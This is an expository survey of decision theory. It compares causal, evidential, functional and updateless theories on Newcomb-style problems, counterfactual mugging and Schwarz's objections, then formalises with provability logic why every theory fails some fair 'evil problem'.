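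In Newcomb's problem, the result depends on what we vary and what we hold constant. If we vary the act and hold the contents of the opaque box constant, two-boxers finish $1,000 ahead. If we vary the theory people use, starting before the prediction, the contents vary too, and people who use a one-boxing theory usually get $1 million. Both experiments measure causal effects. Greene therefore thinks that someone can care only about causal effects and still favour one-boxing, and that the argument over how to define expected value is a distraction.

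The idea of judging a rule by its results comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. In one of his games, two people in separate rooms each name heads or tails, and both win a prize if they match. Standard game theory gives no reason to prefer heads or tails, so it implies that players should pick at random, which wins half the time. Most people say "heads", and they win much more often. Schelling held that the best rule anyone can find for such a game is rational, whatever the reasoning behind it.

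One difficulty is that rational choice depends on what the agent believes, while winnings depend on what is true. In Nozick's original puzzle, the agent is enormously confident in the predictor, but we can't infer from that confidence who gets rich if the predictor is a fraud. Greene's solution is to calculate average winnings in an imagined world that matches the agent's beliefs. If the agent believes that the predictor is right 99% of the time, then it is right 99% of the time in that world.

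Greene places three conditions on a test of decision theories. The agents must have accurate beliefs. They must also have unlimited capacity to think, since mistakes in calculation would otherwise affect the results. Finally, the test must be fair, meaning that the rewards must not refer to the theory an agent uses. Newcomb's problem meets this fairness condition. To study agents with limited time, Greene would fix the time limit and the set of problems and compare weighted averages.

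### Transparent boxes and the smoking lesion

In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, the predictor puts the million in its box only if it forecasts that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, will leave the $1,000 behind. CDT recommends taking both boxes. So does EDT, because leaving the $1,000 gives no good news to an agent who can already see the million. The predictor foresees this, so users of either theory almost never find the million, while users of a theory that recommends leaving the $1,000 nearly always do. These users can ask EDT users why they aren't rich, and Greene concludes that EDT users' wealth in the classic problem doesn't vindicate their theory.

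In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion makes people love smoking and usually gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Yudkowsky and Soares value smoking at $1,000 and escaping cancer at $1,000,000, and put the risk of cancer at 99% with the lesion and 1% without. Neither an agent's act nor its theory affects whether it has the lesion, so abstaining costs $1,000 and prevents no cancer. On the usual reading, EDT still recommends abstaining, because smoking is evidence of the lesion.

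| | Classic Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb, both boxes full | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Take both | Take both | Smoke |
| EDT | Take one | Take both | Abstain |
| Most successful when theories vary | Take one | Take one | Smoke |

By Eells's argument about agents who know their own desires, EDT users would smoke, but they would also two-box. Soares and Fallenstein offer a case that they think his defence doesn't cover. An investing agent believes there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher knows whether there is a scandal and can predict the agent perfectly. The researcher demands $100 million only if either there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. An EDT user who receives the demand pays, because paying is proof that there is no scandal. EDT users therefore lose $100 million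 99.6% of the time and $150 million the rest of the time, an average of $100.2 million. Agents who refuse lose money only when there is a scandal, an average of $600,000.

Greene suspects that no theory does best in every appropriate test, but leaves the question open. On this view, a theory is a better guide to rationality to the extent that it beats others on the problems under study, which someone must still choose.

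### Gauthier, McClennen and Meacham

Greene examines three earlier theories that tie rationality to success, each of which tries to repair a fault in the one before. David Gauthier's 1986 proposal, as Greene states it, is that if following a plan maximizes expected utility at some time, the agent should perform the later acts it includes. The best plan before the prediction is to one-box, but once the prediction has been made, the best plan is to two-box. The proposal doesn't fix when the agent should evaluate plans, so it gives no definite answer.

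Edward McClennen's "resolute chooser" evaluates a plan at the time the agent resolves to follow it. An agent who hears about the predictor in advance can resolve to one-box and later act on that resolution. But Newcomb's problem usually comes as a surprise, so the agent has made no resolution, and McClennen's theory gives the same advice as CDT.

Christopher Meacham replaced actual commitments with hypothetical ones. In his "cohesive" decision theory, the agent asks what it would have bound itself to do before it had any evidence. A comprehensive strategy *CS* assigns an act to every decision problem, and its cohesive expected utility is

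CoEU(*CS*) = Σ *ic*(*w* : *CS*) × *u*(*w*).

The sum is over possible worlds *w*, where *u*(*w*) is the value of a world and *ic* gives the agent's initial probabilities. Meacham left open whether the colon should mean "given the evidence that the agent follows *CS*" or "given what following *CS* would cause". Greene points out that the evidential reading fails the smoking test, because a strategy of abstaining is evidence of having no lesion.

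The causal reading passes that test but has difficulty with the classic problem. Suppose the predictor makes its forecast at noon on 1 July 2017. Binding oneself to one-box helps only before noon, and an agent with no evidence doesn't know what time it is. If the agent assigns probability *q* to the forecast still being in the future, and the predictor is nearly perfect, binding gains about $1,000,000 × *q* and costs $1,000, so one-boxing is the better strategy only if *q* is above 0.001. Greene doubts that an agent with no evidence has a definite probability for where it is in time. Even if it does, moving the forecast to an earlier date can change the recommendation while one-boxing theories remain just as profitable.

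### Choosing the output of a function

Functional decision theory (FDT) drops the reference to time, and Greene suggests that it might solve Meacham's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares set it out at length, and *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) presented it in the *Journal of Philosophy*. An FDT agent regards its decision as the output of a mathematical function that may also run elsewhere, such as in a twin's head or a predictor's model. The agent asks which output of that function would lead to the best outcome.

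Yudkowsky and Soares explain the idea with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither affects the other, but if both work properly, both display 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048. They say both displays *subjunctively depend* on the same function. If both calculators happen to be pink, their colours have no such link, because one would still be pink if the other were a different colour. FDT treats an accurate predictor like the second calculator and a lesion like the colour.

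The theories share a formula for expected value and differ in what they imagine changing. If *V* is the value of the outcome, *x* is what the agent has observed and *a* is an act, the agent maximizes over *a*:

- EDT: E(*V* | observation = *x*, act = *a*)
- CDT: E(*V* | do(act = *a*)), with probabilities updated on *x*
- FDT: E(*V* | do(FDT(*x*) = *a*))

The "do" means setting something to a value and letting the change spread to whatever depends on it. CDT starts with the physical act and traces its effects, while FDT starts with the function's output, so the change also spreads to predictions of that output. FDT users therefore take one box in both versions of Newcomb's problem and smoke in the smoking lesion problem.

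People often accept the reasoning more readily in a problem devised by Derek Parfit. A driver finds someone dying in the desert and offers a lift in return for $1,000 from a cash machine in town. The driver can't enforce the deal but detects lies with 99% accuracy. Both CDT and EDT recommend keeping the money once in town, so the driver can tell that their users won't pay and leaves them behind. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that paying in town is equivalent to leaving the $1,000 beside a full box, and they distrust intuitions that support only one of these choices. They add that an EDT user would pay for a blindfold before facing transparent boxes, because the predictor would otherwise foresee the user taking both. FDT users never need to avoid information in this way.

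The title of Levinstein and Soares's paper refers to an old story. Death, who predicts people perfectly, tells a man in Damascus that they will meet tomorrow. The man can stay or flee to Aleppo, and Death will be in whichever city he chooses. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, fleeing costs $1,000, so an FDT user stays. A CDT user has a reason to flee if he expects to stay, and a reason to stay if he expects to flee. A procedure that Joyce endorses settles this by giving Damascus a probability of 50.05%. Yudkowsky and Soares then offer the man, for $1, a truly random coin that Death can't predict. They argue that a CDT user would decline, because CDT already treats Death's location as independent of the man's choice. Greene's test favours buying the coin, since half of the buyers survive. Greene also sketches a reply for CDT, in which the man is really choosing between a predictable and an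 unpredictable way of breaking a tie, and CDT recommends the unpredictable one.

MIRI announced in *New paper* (2017) that FDT outperforms all earlier theories in every problem that Levinstein and Soares consider. Yudkowsky and Soares say more cautiously that FDT appears superior when the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in the dilemma at hand, and that they have found no intuitively fair dilemma in which it loses to a rival. They admit that nobody has made this notion of fairness precise. The restriction to intuitively fair dilemmas matters because every theory provably fails some problem that is fair in the formal sense.

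### Policy selection and counterfactual mugging

Soares and Fallenstein identify two separate ideas behind theories of this kind. One is *policy selection*, in which the agent finds the best policy and then does what that policy prescribes for what it has observed. They argue that this can't do worse than choosing an act after each observation, because a policy can always copy what an agent choosing that way would do, though such an agent can't always copy the best policy.

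Counterfactual mugging, a puzzle due to Vladimir Nesov, shows the difference. In the version in *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), a perfect predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. The agent knows the rules, and the coin has landed heads.

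Paying now loses $10, so CDT and EDT recommend refusing. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × (−$10) + ½ × $100 = $45, compared with $0 for refusing. Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, evaluates policies with the probabilities the agent had before the toss, so it recommends paying.

UDT can recommend acting on what the agent learns, depending on how Omega sets the reward. In a variation by Demski and colleagues, the coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and Omega shows the agent some practice tosses first. If Omega bases the reward on what the agent would do after seeing those same tosses, paying is worthwhile when the probability of heads, given the tosses, is below 10/11. Nine heads in nine tosses bring the probability to exactly 10/11, so the agent should refuse after ten heads in ten. If Omega instead averages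 over everything the agent might have seen, the agent should pay regardless of which tosses it has seen, because a plan to pay after a series of tosses with probability *r* costs at most $10*r* and adds $50*r* to the expected reward.

Dai's original version, UDT 1.0, selects one response at a time, so an agent using it can fail to coordinate its own choices. Suppose an agent chooses between a red and a green button twice. Its memory of the first choice is erased, but a message tells it which round it is in. It gets $10 for choosing green twice, $5 for choosing red twice and nothing for a mixture. Under UDT 1.0, the agent will choose red if it thinks the probability that its other choice is red is above 2/3. UDT 1.1 selects the whole policy at once, so it chooses green twice.

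### The missing account of logical counterfactuals

Policy selection alone doesn't help an agent in a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. In Soares and Fallenstein's version, both get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. An agent that selects policies by their causal effects still defects, because its policy has no effect on the copy. The other idea they identify is to imagine the algorithm's output changing everywhere the algorithm runs. The copy's choice then changes too, so the agent gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting.

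This requires the agent to suppose something impossible. If its algorithm returns "cooperate", then the statement that it returns "defect" is mathematically false, like 2 + 2 = 5. In classical logic, a contradiction implies every statement, including that defecting pays a billion. Yet some impossible suppositions seem meaningful. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, note that people can imagine internet encryption failing if P equalled NP, that is, if every problem whose solutions are quick to check were also quick to solve. That reasoning would seem just as good after someone proved that P doesn't equal NP.

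Soares and Fallenstein consider a diagram with a node for each algorithm, in which the agent changes its own node and traces the effects. Drawing the diagram requires recognizing the same algorithm when it is written in a different programming language or in deliberately obscure code. The diagram must also account for opponents that only partly resemble the agent. One might copy the agent 80% of the time and do the opposite otherwise, while another might act on a rough model of the agent without containing its algorithm. Soares and Fallenstein know of no rule that determines how changing one logical fact should affect another.

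Yudkowsky and Soares call this the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT, but consider it a technical difficulty, not a philosophical one. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about unproved conjectures that may turn out to be contradictions. The comparison has some force, since an agent that is still deliberating doesn't know its own output either, but the comparison doesn't supply the missing rule. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, a post based on his referee's report on a version of their paper, Schwarz asks what stays fixed when an agent supposes a different output for one problem. If outputs for other problems may change too, FDT might recommend an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem. Until someone answers such questions, FDT's results in new cases depend partly on which links its users decide to draw.

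### Blackmail, Procreation and Bomb

Schwarz's best-known objections concern cases where the links are clear. Suppose a blackmailer can ruin you, and a single payment of $1 will end the blackmail permanently. FDT recommends refusing, because the blackmailer would probably have left a known refuser alone. Schwarz finds this insane because the blackmail has already happened and you can no longer avoid it. He concedes that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

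He also disputes that FDT users do better. A blackmail case from Yudkowsky and Soares makes the disagreement precise. A blackmailer has a program that will cost the victim $1,000,000 unless the victim pays her $1,000. She runs it only on people she expects to pay. Suppose she always recognizes payers but mistakes 0.09% of refusers for payers. Nine out of 10,000 refusers would then lose $1,000,000 each.

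| Average loss | Agents who pay | Agents who refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Among everyone the blackmailer assesses | $1,000 | $900 |
| Among those who receive the threat | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |

FDT recommends refusing, since $900 is less than $1,000. With an error rate of 0.11%, refusers would lose $1,100 on average, and FDT would recommend paying. (Yudkowsky and Soares print 0.011%, evidently a slip.) Schwarz thinks it is more adequate to compare people who face the same choice, however they came to face it, and by that measure selfish CDT users generally do better.

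One commenter replied that the situations in which CDT users do better can't occur if predictors never err, and are rare if predictors seldom err. Schwarz accepted that selfish FDT users often do better on average across a population, but denied that this is the right test. Another defender argued that the person facing the threat might be only hypothetical, imagined by the blackmailer while deciding whether to make the threat, and that refusing makes this likely. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical.

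Schwarz's Procreation case is harder for FDT, because even the population average seems to count against it. A man knows that having children would make his life miserable, but he would prefer a miserable life to never having existed. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended childlessness, he would probably not exist, so FDT recommends having children. Schwarz concludes that FDT users live much worse lives here than CDT users. A defender called the story inconsistent, because a line of ancestors who all reasoned this way has no beginning. Schwarz replied that he meant only that the father probably chose the same way, and that he saw no statistical sense in which FDT users do better.

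Greene's causal test appears to give the same answer as Schwarz in this case. Greene's experiments begin when an agent could adopt a theory. If a prediction was made before the agent was born, varying the agent's theory can't affect it. An experiment that varied the prediction anyway would test whatever produced the agent. Likewise, a son's theory can't affect his father's decision. So a theory can pass Greene's three tests for the reason he gives and still differ from FDT in other cases.

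In 2019 the philosopher William MacAskill posed a higher-stakes case called Bomb. An agent, the last person in the universe, must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will certainly kill whoever takes it, and taking the right box costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb there because she predicted that the agent would take the right box, and she left a note saying so. If she had predicted left, she would have put no bomb in the box. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases. FDT recommends taking the left box, because a policy of doing so saves $100 almost every time and kills with a probability of only 10⁻²⁴. The $100 outweighs that risk unless dying is worse than losing 10²⁶ dollars.

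MacAskill held that an agent who is certain what each option will bring should choose the option with the best result. One defender of functional decision theory objected that this principle rules out profitable bets. Suppose a good predictor offers a coin toss that wins the agent $2 or loses $1, but pays out only if it predicts that the agent would pay after losing. Someone who follows the principle would refuse to pay after losing, so the predictor never pays them. Someone who would pay makes an average of 50 cents. A critic can accept missing out on such bets and still refuse an option that is certain to blow them up.

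Both sides of these disputes can accept every figure, so the claim that FDT wins is incomplete until someone specifies whose results to average and from what moment. With those details, the claim is useful to anyone building an agent, and Schwarz agrees that an engineer should consider which problems an agent will attract. But he would build an agent that uses CDT, cares about others, and has enough pride to hurt itself rather than submit, which would deter blackmailers as FDT does. His agent would still take both boxes from Newcomb's predictor, but he thinks such predictors practically never occur in a world like ours. For someone who denies that the average across a population determines which act is rational, a higher average for FDT has no bearing on what to do with the bomb.

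### Would an agent keep its own procedure?

Another standard, *reflective stability*, does not require choosing a group to average over. A procedure is reflectively stable if an agent that uses it and can rewrite itself would, judging by its own standards, see no reason to switch to another.

CDT can recommend its own replacement. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a CDT user that will soon play the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. If it rewrites itself to cooperate before the copying, the copy will inherit the change, so it expects a payoff of 2 instead of 1, and CDT recommends the rewrite. After the copying, a rewrite would no longer affect the copy, and CDT recommends against it. Some causal decision theorists, including Joyce, accept that rational agents can be inconsistent over time in this way. Yudkowsky and Soares would reserve the word "rational" for procedures that our best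 theory of choice endorses.

A CDT agent that corrects itself wouldn't end up with FDT either. It would adopt a rule that handles predictions made from then on but ignores its links to predictions based on earlier copies of its code. Soares and Fallenstein show how someone could exploit this with an example in which a researcher who holds the agent's original code threatens it with a virus that will cost it $150 million unless it pays $100 million. The agent could change itself beforehand so that it would refuse to pay, but it doesn't, because it regards the researcher's forecast as independent of what it does now. Under some ways of drawing its causal diagram, it would pay $49 million to avoid the change.

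Yudkowsky and Soares say that, as far as they know, FDT is stable in fair problems. Demski and colleagues prove stability results for UDT, which they present as mathematical sketches. Their simplest theorem, for UDT 1.1, assumes that the value of a policy depends only on the agent's outward behaviour. For any policy in which a robot rewires itself with a soldering iron, there is another in which it only pretends to use the iron and then acts as the rewired robot would. The two policies are equally good under this assumption, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, though it might be indifferent.

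The authors find this unsatisfying, because an agent that settles its whole policy in one calculation never has to trust a later self whose choices it can't foresee. They therefore turn to UDT 1.0. One theorem assumes outright that the agent's separate choices fit together, an assumption they themselves call "bold and unjustifiable". Their main theorem replaces it with more detailed assumptions. If *o* is the current observation and *m* is any act of self-modification, it states that

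E(*u* | doing *m* at *o*) ≤ max E(*u* | doing *a* at *o*),

where the maximum is over acts *a* that modify nothing. The proof has three steps:

1. Modifying oneself is worth the same as pretending to, if the later self will make the forced choice anyway.
2. That can't be worth more than the best combination of a present act and a later choice.
3. The later self will choose by UDT 1.0, and the agent expects this choice to be as good as the one in the best combination. So it loses nothing by leaving the later self alone.

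The argument depends most on its last step, which requires the agent to know how good its future choice will be without knowing what the choice is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing the value of your next chess move before you have found it. They also assume that each modification changes only one response and can't force further modifications. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned follow-up that cites the theorem as "DHR25", allows the agent to underestimate its future choice by up to some amount ε. A self-modification can then look better than the best ordinary act by at most ε.

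Stability is also a weak guarantee of good results. An agent that always took the alphabetically first act would keep its rule if another available act always came before "change my rule". UDT users judge their procedure with the same prior that they use to choose policies, so a bad prior can go uncorrected. If an agent's prior gives heads a probability of 95% in counterfactual mugging, it values a policy of paying at −$4.50. It will refuse to pay Omega and see no reason to rewrite itself. If the coin is fair, it will miss an average of $45 a game.

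## A fair problem that any given procedure fails

The argument that every decision theory, including FDT, fails some fair problem comes from *Problematic Problems for TDT*, which drnickbone posted on the forum LessWrong in 2012. TDT, or timeless decision theory, is Yudkowsky's predecessor to FDT. Like FDT, it recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem.

Omega, who is always truthful, presents a player with Newcomb's two boxes. Before the player came in, Omega simulated a TDT agent facing this same problem. Omega put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the simulated agent took only that box, and nothing if the simulated agent took both. The other box always holds $1,000. Omega tells the player all of this except what the simulated agent did.

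A TDT user treats its own choice and the simulated agent's choice as results of the same computation. It therefore expects $1,000 from taking both boxes and $1,000,000 from taking only the opaque box, so it takes only the opaque box. A CDT user can follow this reasoning, conclude that the opaque box is full, take both boxes and get $1,001,000. An EDT user can do the same, because its choice is no evidence of what a TDT agent did. The gap can be much larger than $1,000. If Omega put $999,000 in the first box, the TDT user would still leave it behind, and the others would get $1,999,000. The same argument applies to a UDT player when the simulated agent uses UDT.

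### Does the problem discriminate?

In drnickbone's problem, Omega never examines the player. The simulated agent took one box, so the opaque box is full for everybody. Anyone who takes it alone gets $1,000,000, and anyone who takes both gets $1,001,000. Omega would be unfair, in the same way as a world that rewards alphabetical agents, if it left the opaque box empty whenever it detected a TDT user.

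Some readers still suspected hidden discrimination, because every other player knows that it isn't the simulated agent and a TDT user can't know this. One reader imagined two TDT programs, Alice and Bob, that differ only in a comment giving the program's name. If Omega reveals that it simulated Alice, Bob can detect the difference and safely take both boxes. But in another problem Omega simulates Bob, and Bob has to leave the $1,000 behind. Omega could also reveal only that the simulated program uses TDT, and then neither program could rule out being the simulated one. drnickbone also worried that programs that exploit such small differences might stop cooperating with each other in a prisoner's dilemma.

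In a later variant, Omega tosses a fair coin and simulates a CDT agent after heads and a TDT agent after tails. The simulated CDT agent takes both boxes and the simulated TDT agent takes only the opaque one, so the opaque box is empty after heads and full after tails. TDT users average $500,000 and CDT users $501,000. Yet the TDT user has no better choice, since taking both boxes would leave it with $1,000. The CDT user gets more than the TDT user, but it could have had $1,000,000 by being an agent that takes one box.

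Whether the TDT user could have done better in the original problem depends on what we change. A different agent in its place can get $1,001,000. But if we keep the TDT user and suppose that its algorithm gives a different answer, the simulated agent's answer changes too, and the TDT user gets only $1,000. The formal definition of fairness compares different agents, as in the first case. Rewriting itself as a CDT agent wouldn't help the TDT user either if the simulated agent, with the same reasons, would have done the same.

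This problem doesn't defeat every theory. If Omega simulates a CDT agent instead, the opaque box is empty, and nobody can get more than the $1,000 that CDT users get. A general argument needs a problem that penalizes making the same choice as the simulated agent, whatever that choice is. *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)*, a post from 2018, describes a simple one, the *evil problem*. The player may take one of two boxes. Omega works out which box a certain theory would take and puts $1,000 in the other. One box is also shiny, which the player values at $10. A user of the targeted theory expects no money from either box, so it takes the shiny one. Users of other theories can work this out, take the plain box and get $1,000.

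### A logic for agents that reason about their environment

The story is circular, because Omega simulates an agent facing "this same problem", which itself includes Omega simulating an agent facing this same problem. One reader doubted that anybody could tell from the English description whether such a problem exists. Benja Fallenstein, Soares's co-author, later settled this with a version in mathematical logic.

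In Fallenstein's version, the environment is a program that can run the agent to find out what the agent does. The agent has the environment's source code and looks for proofs about it, such as a proof that taking one box leads to $1,000,000. The agent can't run the environment, because the two programs would then call each other forever.

*Provability logic* gives a compact notation for this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* describes it as a tool for investigating what theories of arithmetic can express about their own provability. Fallenstein uses a system called GL, after Kurt Gödel and Martin Löb, which adds one symbol, the box, to the ordinary logic of "and", "or" and "not". The formula □φ means that φ is provable in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. If ⊥ stands for a contradiction and ¬ for "not", then ¬□⊥ means that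 PA is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

As *A primer on provability logic* explains, GL proves a formula exactly when PA proves every arithmetical statement that results from filling in the formula's variables. The primer also gives the result that makes self-reference safe, the *fixed-point theorem*. Suppose that in a formula *F*(*p*), the variable *p* appears only inside boxes. Then there is a formula *H*, without *p*, for which GL proves

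*H* ↔ *F*(*H*),

where ↔ means that both sides are true or both are false. A computer program can find *H*, and GL proves any two solutions equivalent. For example, if *F*(*p*) is ¬□*p*, or "*p* is not provable", the solution is ¬□⊥. The box is essential, because *p* ↔ ¬*p* has no solution. The theorem also covers several formulas that refer to one another.

Fallenstein defines four kinds of object, each a sequence of formulas. "Universe" here means an environment with an agent in it, and outcomes are ordered from best to worst.

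| Object | Formulas | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | *A*₁, …, *A*ₘ | *A*ᵢ means that the agent takes action *i* |
| Universe | *U*₁, …, *U*ₙ | *U*ⱼ means that the *j*th-best outcome occurs |
| Decision problem | *P*₁(*a*), …, *P*ₙ(*a*) | A universe with a slot *a* for an agent |
| Decision theory | *T*₁(*u*), …, *T*ₘ(*u*) | An agent with a slot *u* for a universe |

For each sequence, GL must prove that exactly one of the formulas is true, but it need not prove which one. For instance, the pair (¬□⊥, □⊥) is a legitimate agent. It takes action 1 if PA is consistent and action 2 if PA is inconsistent. PA proves that the agent takes exactly one of these actions but, if PA is consistent, can't prove that the agent takes action 1.

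A decision theory must also keep the universe's formulas inside boxes, which means that an agent may use what is provable about its universe but may not run it. If we put a problem *P* into the slot of a theory *T*, everything in *P* is then inside boxes, including the slot for the agent. The fixed-point theorem therefore gives an agent *A* that satisfies *A* ↔ *T*(*P*(*A*)) and obtains the outcome *P*(*A*). Every theory thus has exactly one action and one outcome in every problem, up to provable equivalence.

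Fairness becomes *provable extensionality*. A problem has this property if GL proves

(*a* ↔ *b*) → (*P*(*a*) ↔ *P*(*b*)),

or in words, if two agents take the same action, they get the same outcome. Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor qualifies when the program fills the opaque box by running the agent. A problem that gives its best outcome only to agents who *provably* take action 1 doesn't qualify. An agent that always takes action 1 would get that outcome. The agent (¬□⊥, □⊥) also takes action 1 if PA is consistent, but it would miss out because PA can't prove that it does. By contrast, a problem always qualifies if the agent's formulas appear in it only outside boxes. In ordinary logic, replacing a statement with another that has the same truth value can't change the result.

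### Building the evil problem

Let *T* be any decision theory of this kind, with at least two actions and two outcomes. The construction has three steps:

1. Define a game with slots for two actions, *a* and *b*. Different actions bring the best outcome, and identical actions bring the second-best. In symbols, *F*₁(*a*, *b*) is ¬(*a* ↔ *b*), *F*₂(*a*, *b*) is *a* ↔ *b*, and any further outcomes never occur.
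2. Put *T*'s own action in both slots and find the fixed point *B*, which satisfies *B* ↔ *T*(*F*(*B*, *B*)). Since an action always matches itself, *B* is simply what *T* does when the second-best outcome is certain.
3. Keep *B* in the second slot and leave the first open for the player. The evil problem is *P*(*a*) = *F*(*a*, *B*).

We still have to show that *T* takes action *B* in the evil problem, where a different action would bring a better outcome. *T*'s action there is the solution of *A* ↔ *T*(*P*(*A*)). Because *P*(*B*) is *F*(*B*, *B*), *B* is a solution by step 2. All solutions are provably equivalent, so *T*'s action matches *B* and *T* gets the second-best outcome.

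The evil problem meets both of the other requirements. GL proves that the player's action either matches *B* or doesn't, so exactly one outcome occurs. The player's formulas appear only outside boxes, so the problem is provably extensional. *B* may contain boxes, but it doesn't refer to the player.

Beating *T* on this problem takes no skill. If *B* is action 2, the rule "always take action 1" gets the best outcome. Even alphabetical decision theory beats *T* whenever *T*'s choice isn't first in the alphabet.

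To see why *T* can't work out the better action, consider a theory that takes action 1 if PA proves that the best outcome will occur, and action 2 otherwise. When the second-best outcome is certain, PA would have to be inconsistent to prove that the best will occur. So *B* is (□⊥, ¬□⊥), and assuming PA is consistent, the theory takes action 2. The evil problem then gives the best outcome for action 1 and the second-best for action 2. The choice looks easy, but PA can't prove that action 1 brings the best outcome, because that statement is equivalent to the consistency of PA.

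### What the theorem rules out

The theorem implies that no decision theory of the kind Fallenstein defines does best on every provably extensional problem. Adding a special rule to *T* for its evil problem doesn't help, because the amended theory has an evil problem of its own. Readers of drnickbone's post compared this to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, where adding an unprovable sentence to arithmetic as an axiom still leaves other sentences unprovable.

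For any theory we specify, there is a fair problem on which it fails, but which problem that is depends on the theory. No single fair problem defeats every theory, because for any one fair problem, some rule of the form "always take action *i*" gets the best outcome available.

The theorem still allows some theories to be better than others. Each must fail its own evil problem, but some may fail many other problems as well. No theory can dominate every other across the whole class of fair problems, because each does worse than some constant rule on at least one of them. A ranking by weighted average depends partly on how much weight evil problems receive. drnickbone asked whether agents are more likely to meet these problems or ordinary Newcomb problems, and one reader thought the answer would be more useful than knowing whether the new problems are fair.

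### Hiding the choice behind a coin toss

The two-box evil problem depends on Omega's ability to predict exactly what the targeted agent will do. Suppose instead that agents can toss coins that Omega can't observe. If the targeted theory takes each box half the time and Omega bases its decision on one simulated run, the $1,000 is equally likely to be in either box. Every player then gets the $1,000 half the time, whichever box it takes, so no rival does better if we ignore the $10 value of the shiny box.

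Fallenstein pointed out that drnickbone's original post contained a second problem that defeats this defence. The player may take one of ten boxes. Omega calculates how likely a TDT agent is to take each box and puts $1,000,000 in the least likely one, breaking ties by choosing the lowest-numbered box.

The least likely of ten boxes can't have more than a 10% probability of being chosen, so a TDT user wins at most 10% of the time, for an average of $100,000. It reaches this maximum by choosing all the boxes equally often. The tie-breaking rule then puts the money in box 1, where every other player can find it. The problem is still fair because the money is in box 1 for everyone. With *N* boxes, the targeted theory wins at most 1/*N* of the time, so two boxes are enough to halve its average winnings, and adding more makes its chance of winning as small as we like.

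This version requires Omega to recognize an exact tie, since a tiny change in the agent's probabilities could move the money to a different box. One reader suggested allowing Omega only to sample the agent's choices, which would make Omega's response change gradually. In reply, drnickbone said that Omega could analyse the agent's code, or treat the probabilities as equal if a billion runs showed no significant difference.

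The first problem causes trouble without any ties. Suppose a TDT agent takes only the opaque box with probability *q*. The simulated agent does the same, so the opaque box is full with probability *q*, and the TDT user's average winnings are

$1,000,000 × *q* + $1,000 × (1 − *q*).

This is highest when *q* is 1, so the TDT user gains nothing by randomizing. A rival who takes both boxes still gets $1,000 more.

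### Trying to narrow the definition of fairness

Another option is to call evil problems unfair. One reader proposed excluding any problem that simulates a specific decision theory, but conceded that we can't always tell whether a computation is equivalent to such a simulation. Another reader doubted that a definition could exclude exactly the right cases, and likened the attempt to declaring arithmetic complete except for sentences like Gödel's.

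*Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* tries replacing fairness with a condition called "regret-free". The paper considers agents that estimate what each of several strategies would earn and follow the best one. Roughly, an environment is regret-free if such an agent would never have earned more by optimizing for some other world and acting differently as a result. The original evil problem fails this test, but a modified version in which Omega predicts whichever theory the player actually uses passes. Every player then gets either $0 or $10, so no theory is at a special disadvantage.

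The post nevertheless concludes that the condition is inadequate for general use, because someone can still construct regret-free environments in which a chosen theory of a different kind systematically does worse. Defining the condition separately for each agent would avoid this, but a simple agent could then dismiss an ordinary game as unfair to it.

### Matching a rival whose result is known

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, suggested keeping the definition of fairness and weakening the standard of success. He argued that when a CDT agent beats a UDT agent in these problems, it does so by thinking for longer, not by being wiser. It has to work out what the UDT agent does before it can choose, and the problem amounts to a computational question slightly too hard for the UDT agent. In his view, we shouldn't expect UDT with ten years of computing time to match CDT with eleven,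 but a UDT agent told what its rival chooses should be able to do at least as well.

Christiano's diagnosis applies to rivals that reason about the targeted agent, but not to a constant rule, which can win without computing anything. However, a constant rule wins only if it happens to specify the right action, and anyone trying to pick the winning rule in advance would first have to work out the targeted agent's choice. The weaker standard covers both kinds of rival, since an agent can copy either kind equally easily once it knows the result.

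One of Christiano's own cases shows that knowing only the rival's choice isn't always enough. In it, the probability that the opaque box is full equals the probability that a UDT agent takes one box after learning that a CDT agent takes both. A UDT agent that learns of the CDT agent's choice still takes one box, because an agent disposed to take both would find the opaque box empty. The UDT agent gets $1,000,000 and the CDT agent gets $1,001,000. The standard therefore has to let the agent know the rival's outcome as well as its choice. In a fair problem, the agent can then infer that it would get the same outcome by taking the same action.

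Even this standard doesn't require an agent to win every evil problem, because it applies only where the agent can have true information about what a rival does and obtains. Suppose someone tells an agent that a rival took the left box and found $1,000 there, and the agent always acts on such information. If Omega simulated the agent without that information, the agent can take the left box and get the $1,000. If Omega simulated it with the information, the simulated agent took the left box, so Omega put the money in the right one and the information was false. No true report of a rival's success is possible in the second case, so the standard doesn't apply. Where it does apply, a proof-searching version of UDT provably meets it on every provably extensional problem.

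## A proof-searching agent that is optimal on fair problems

In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), Vladimir Slepnev wrote Newcomb's problem as a short computer program. The program runs the agent once to decide whether to fill the opaque box, and again to calculate the payment. As in Fallenstein's framework, the agent searches for proofs about the program that contains it. Slepnev credited the basic idea to Vladimir Nesov and himself. He later restated the agent in the provability logic GL, a version known as *modal UDT*.

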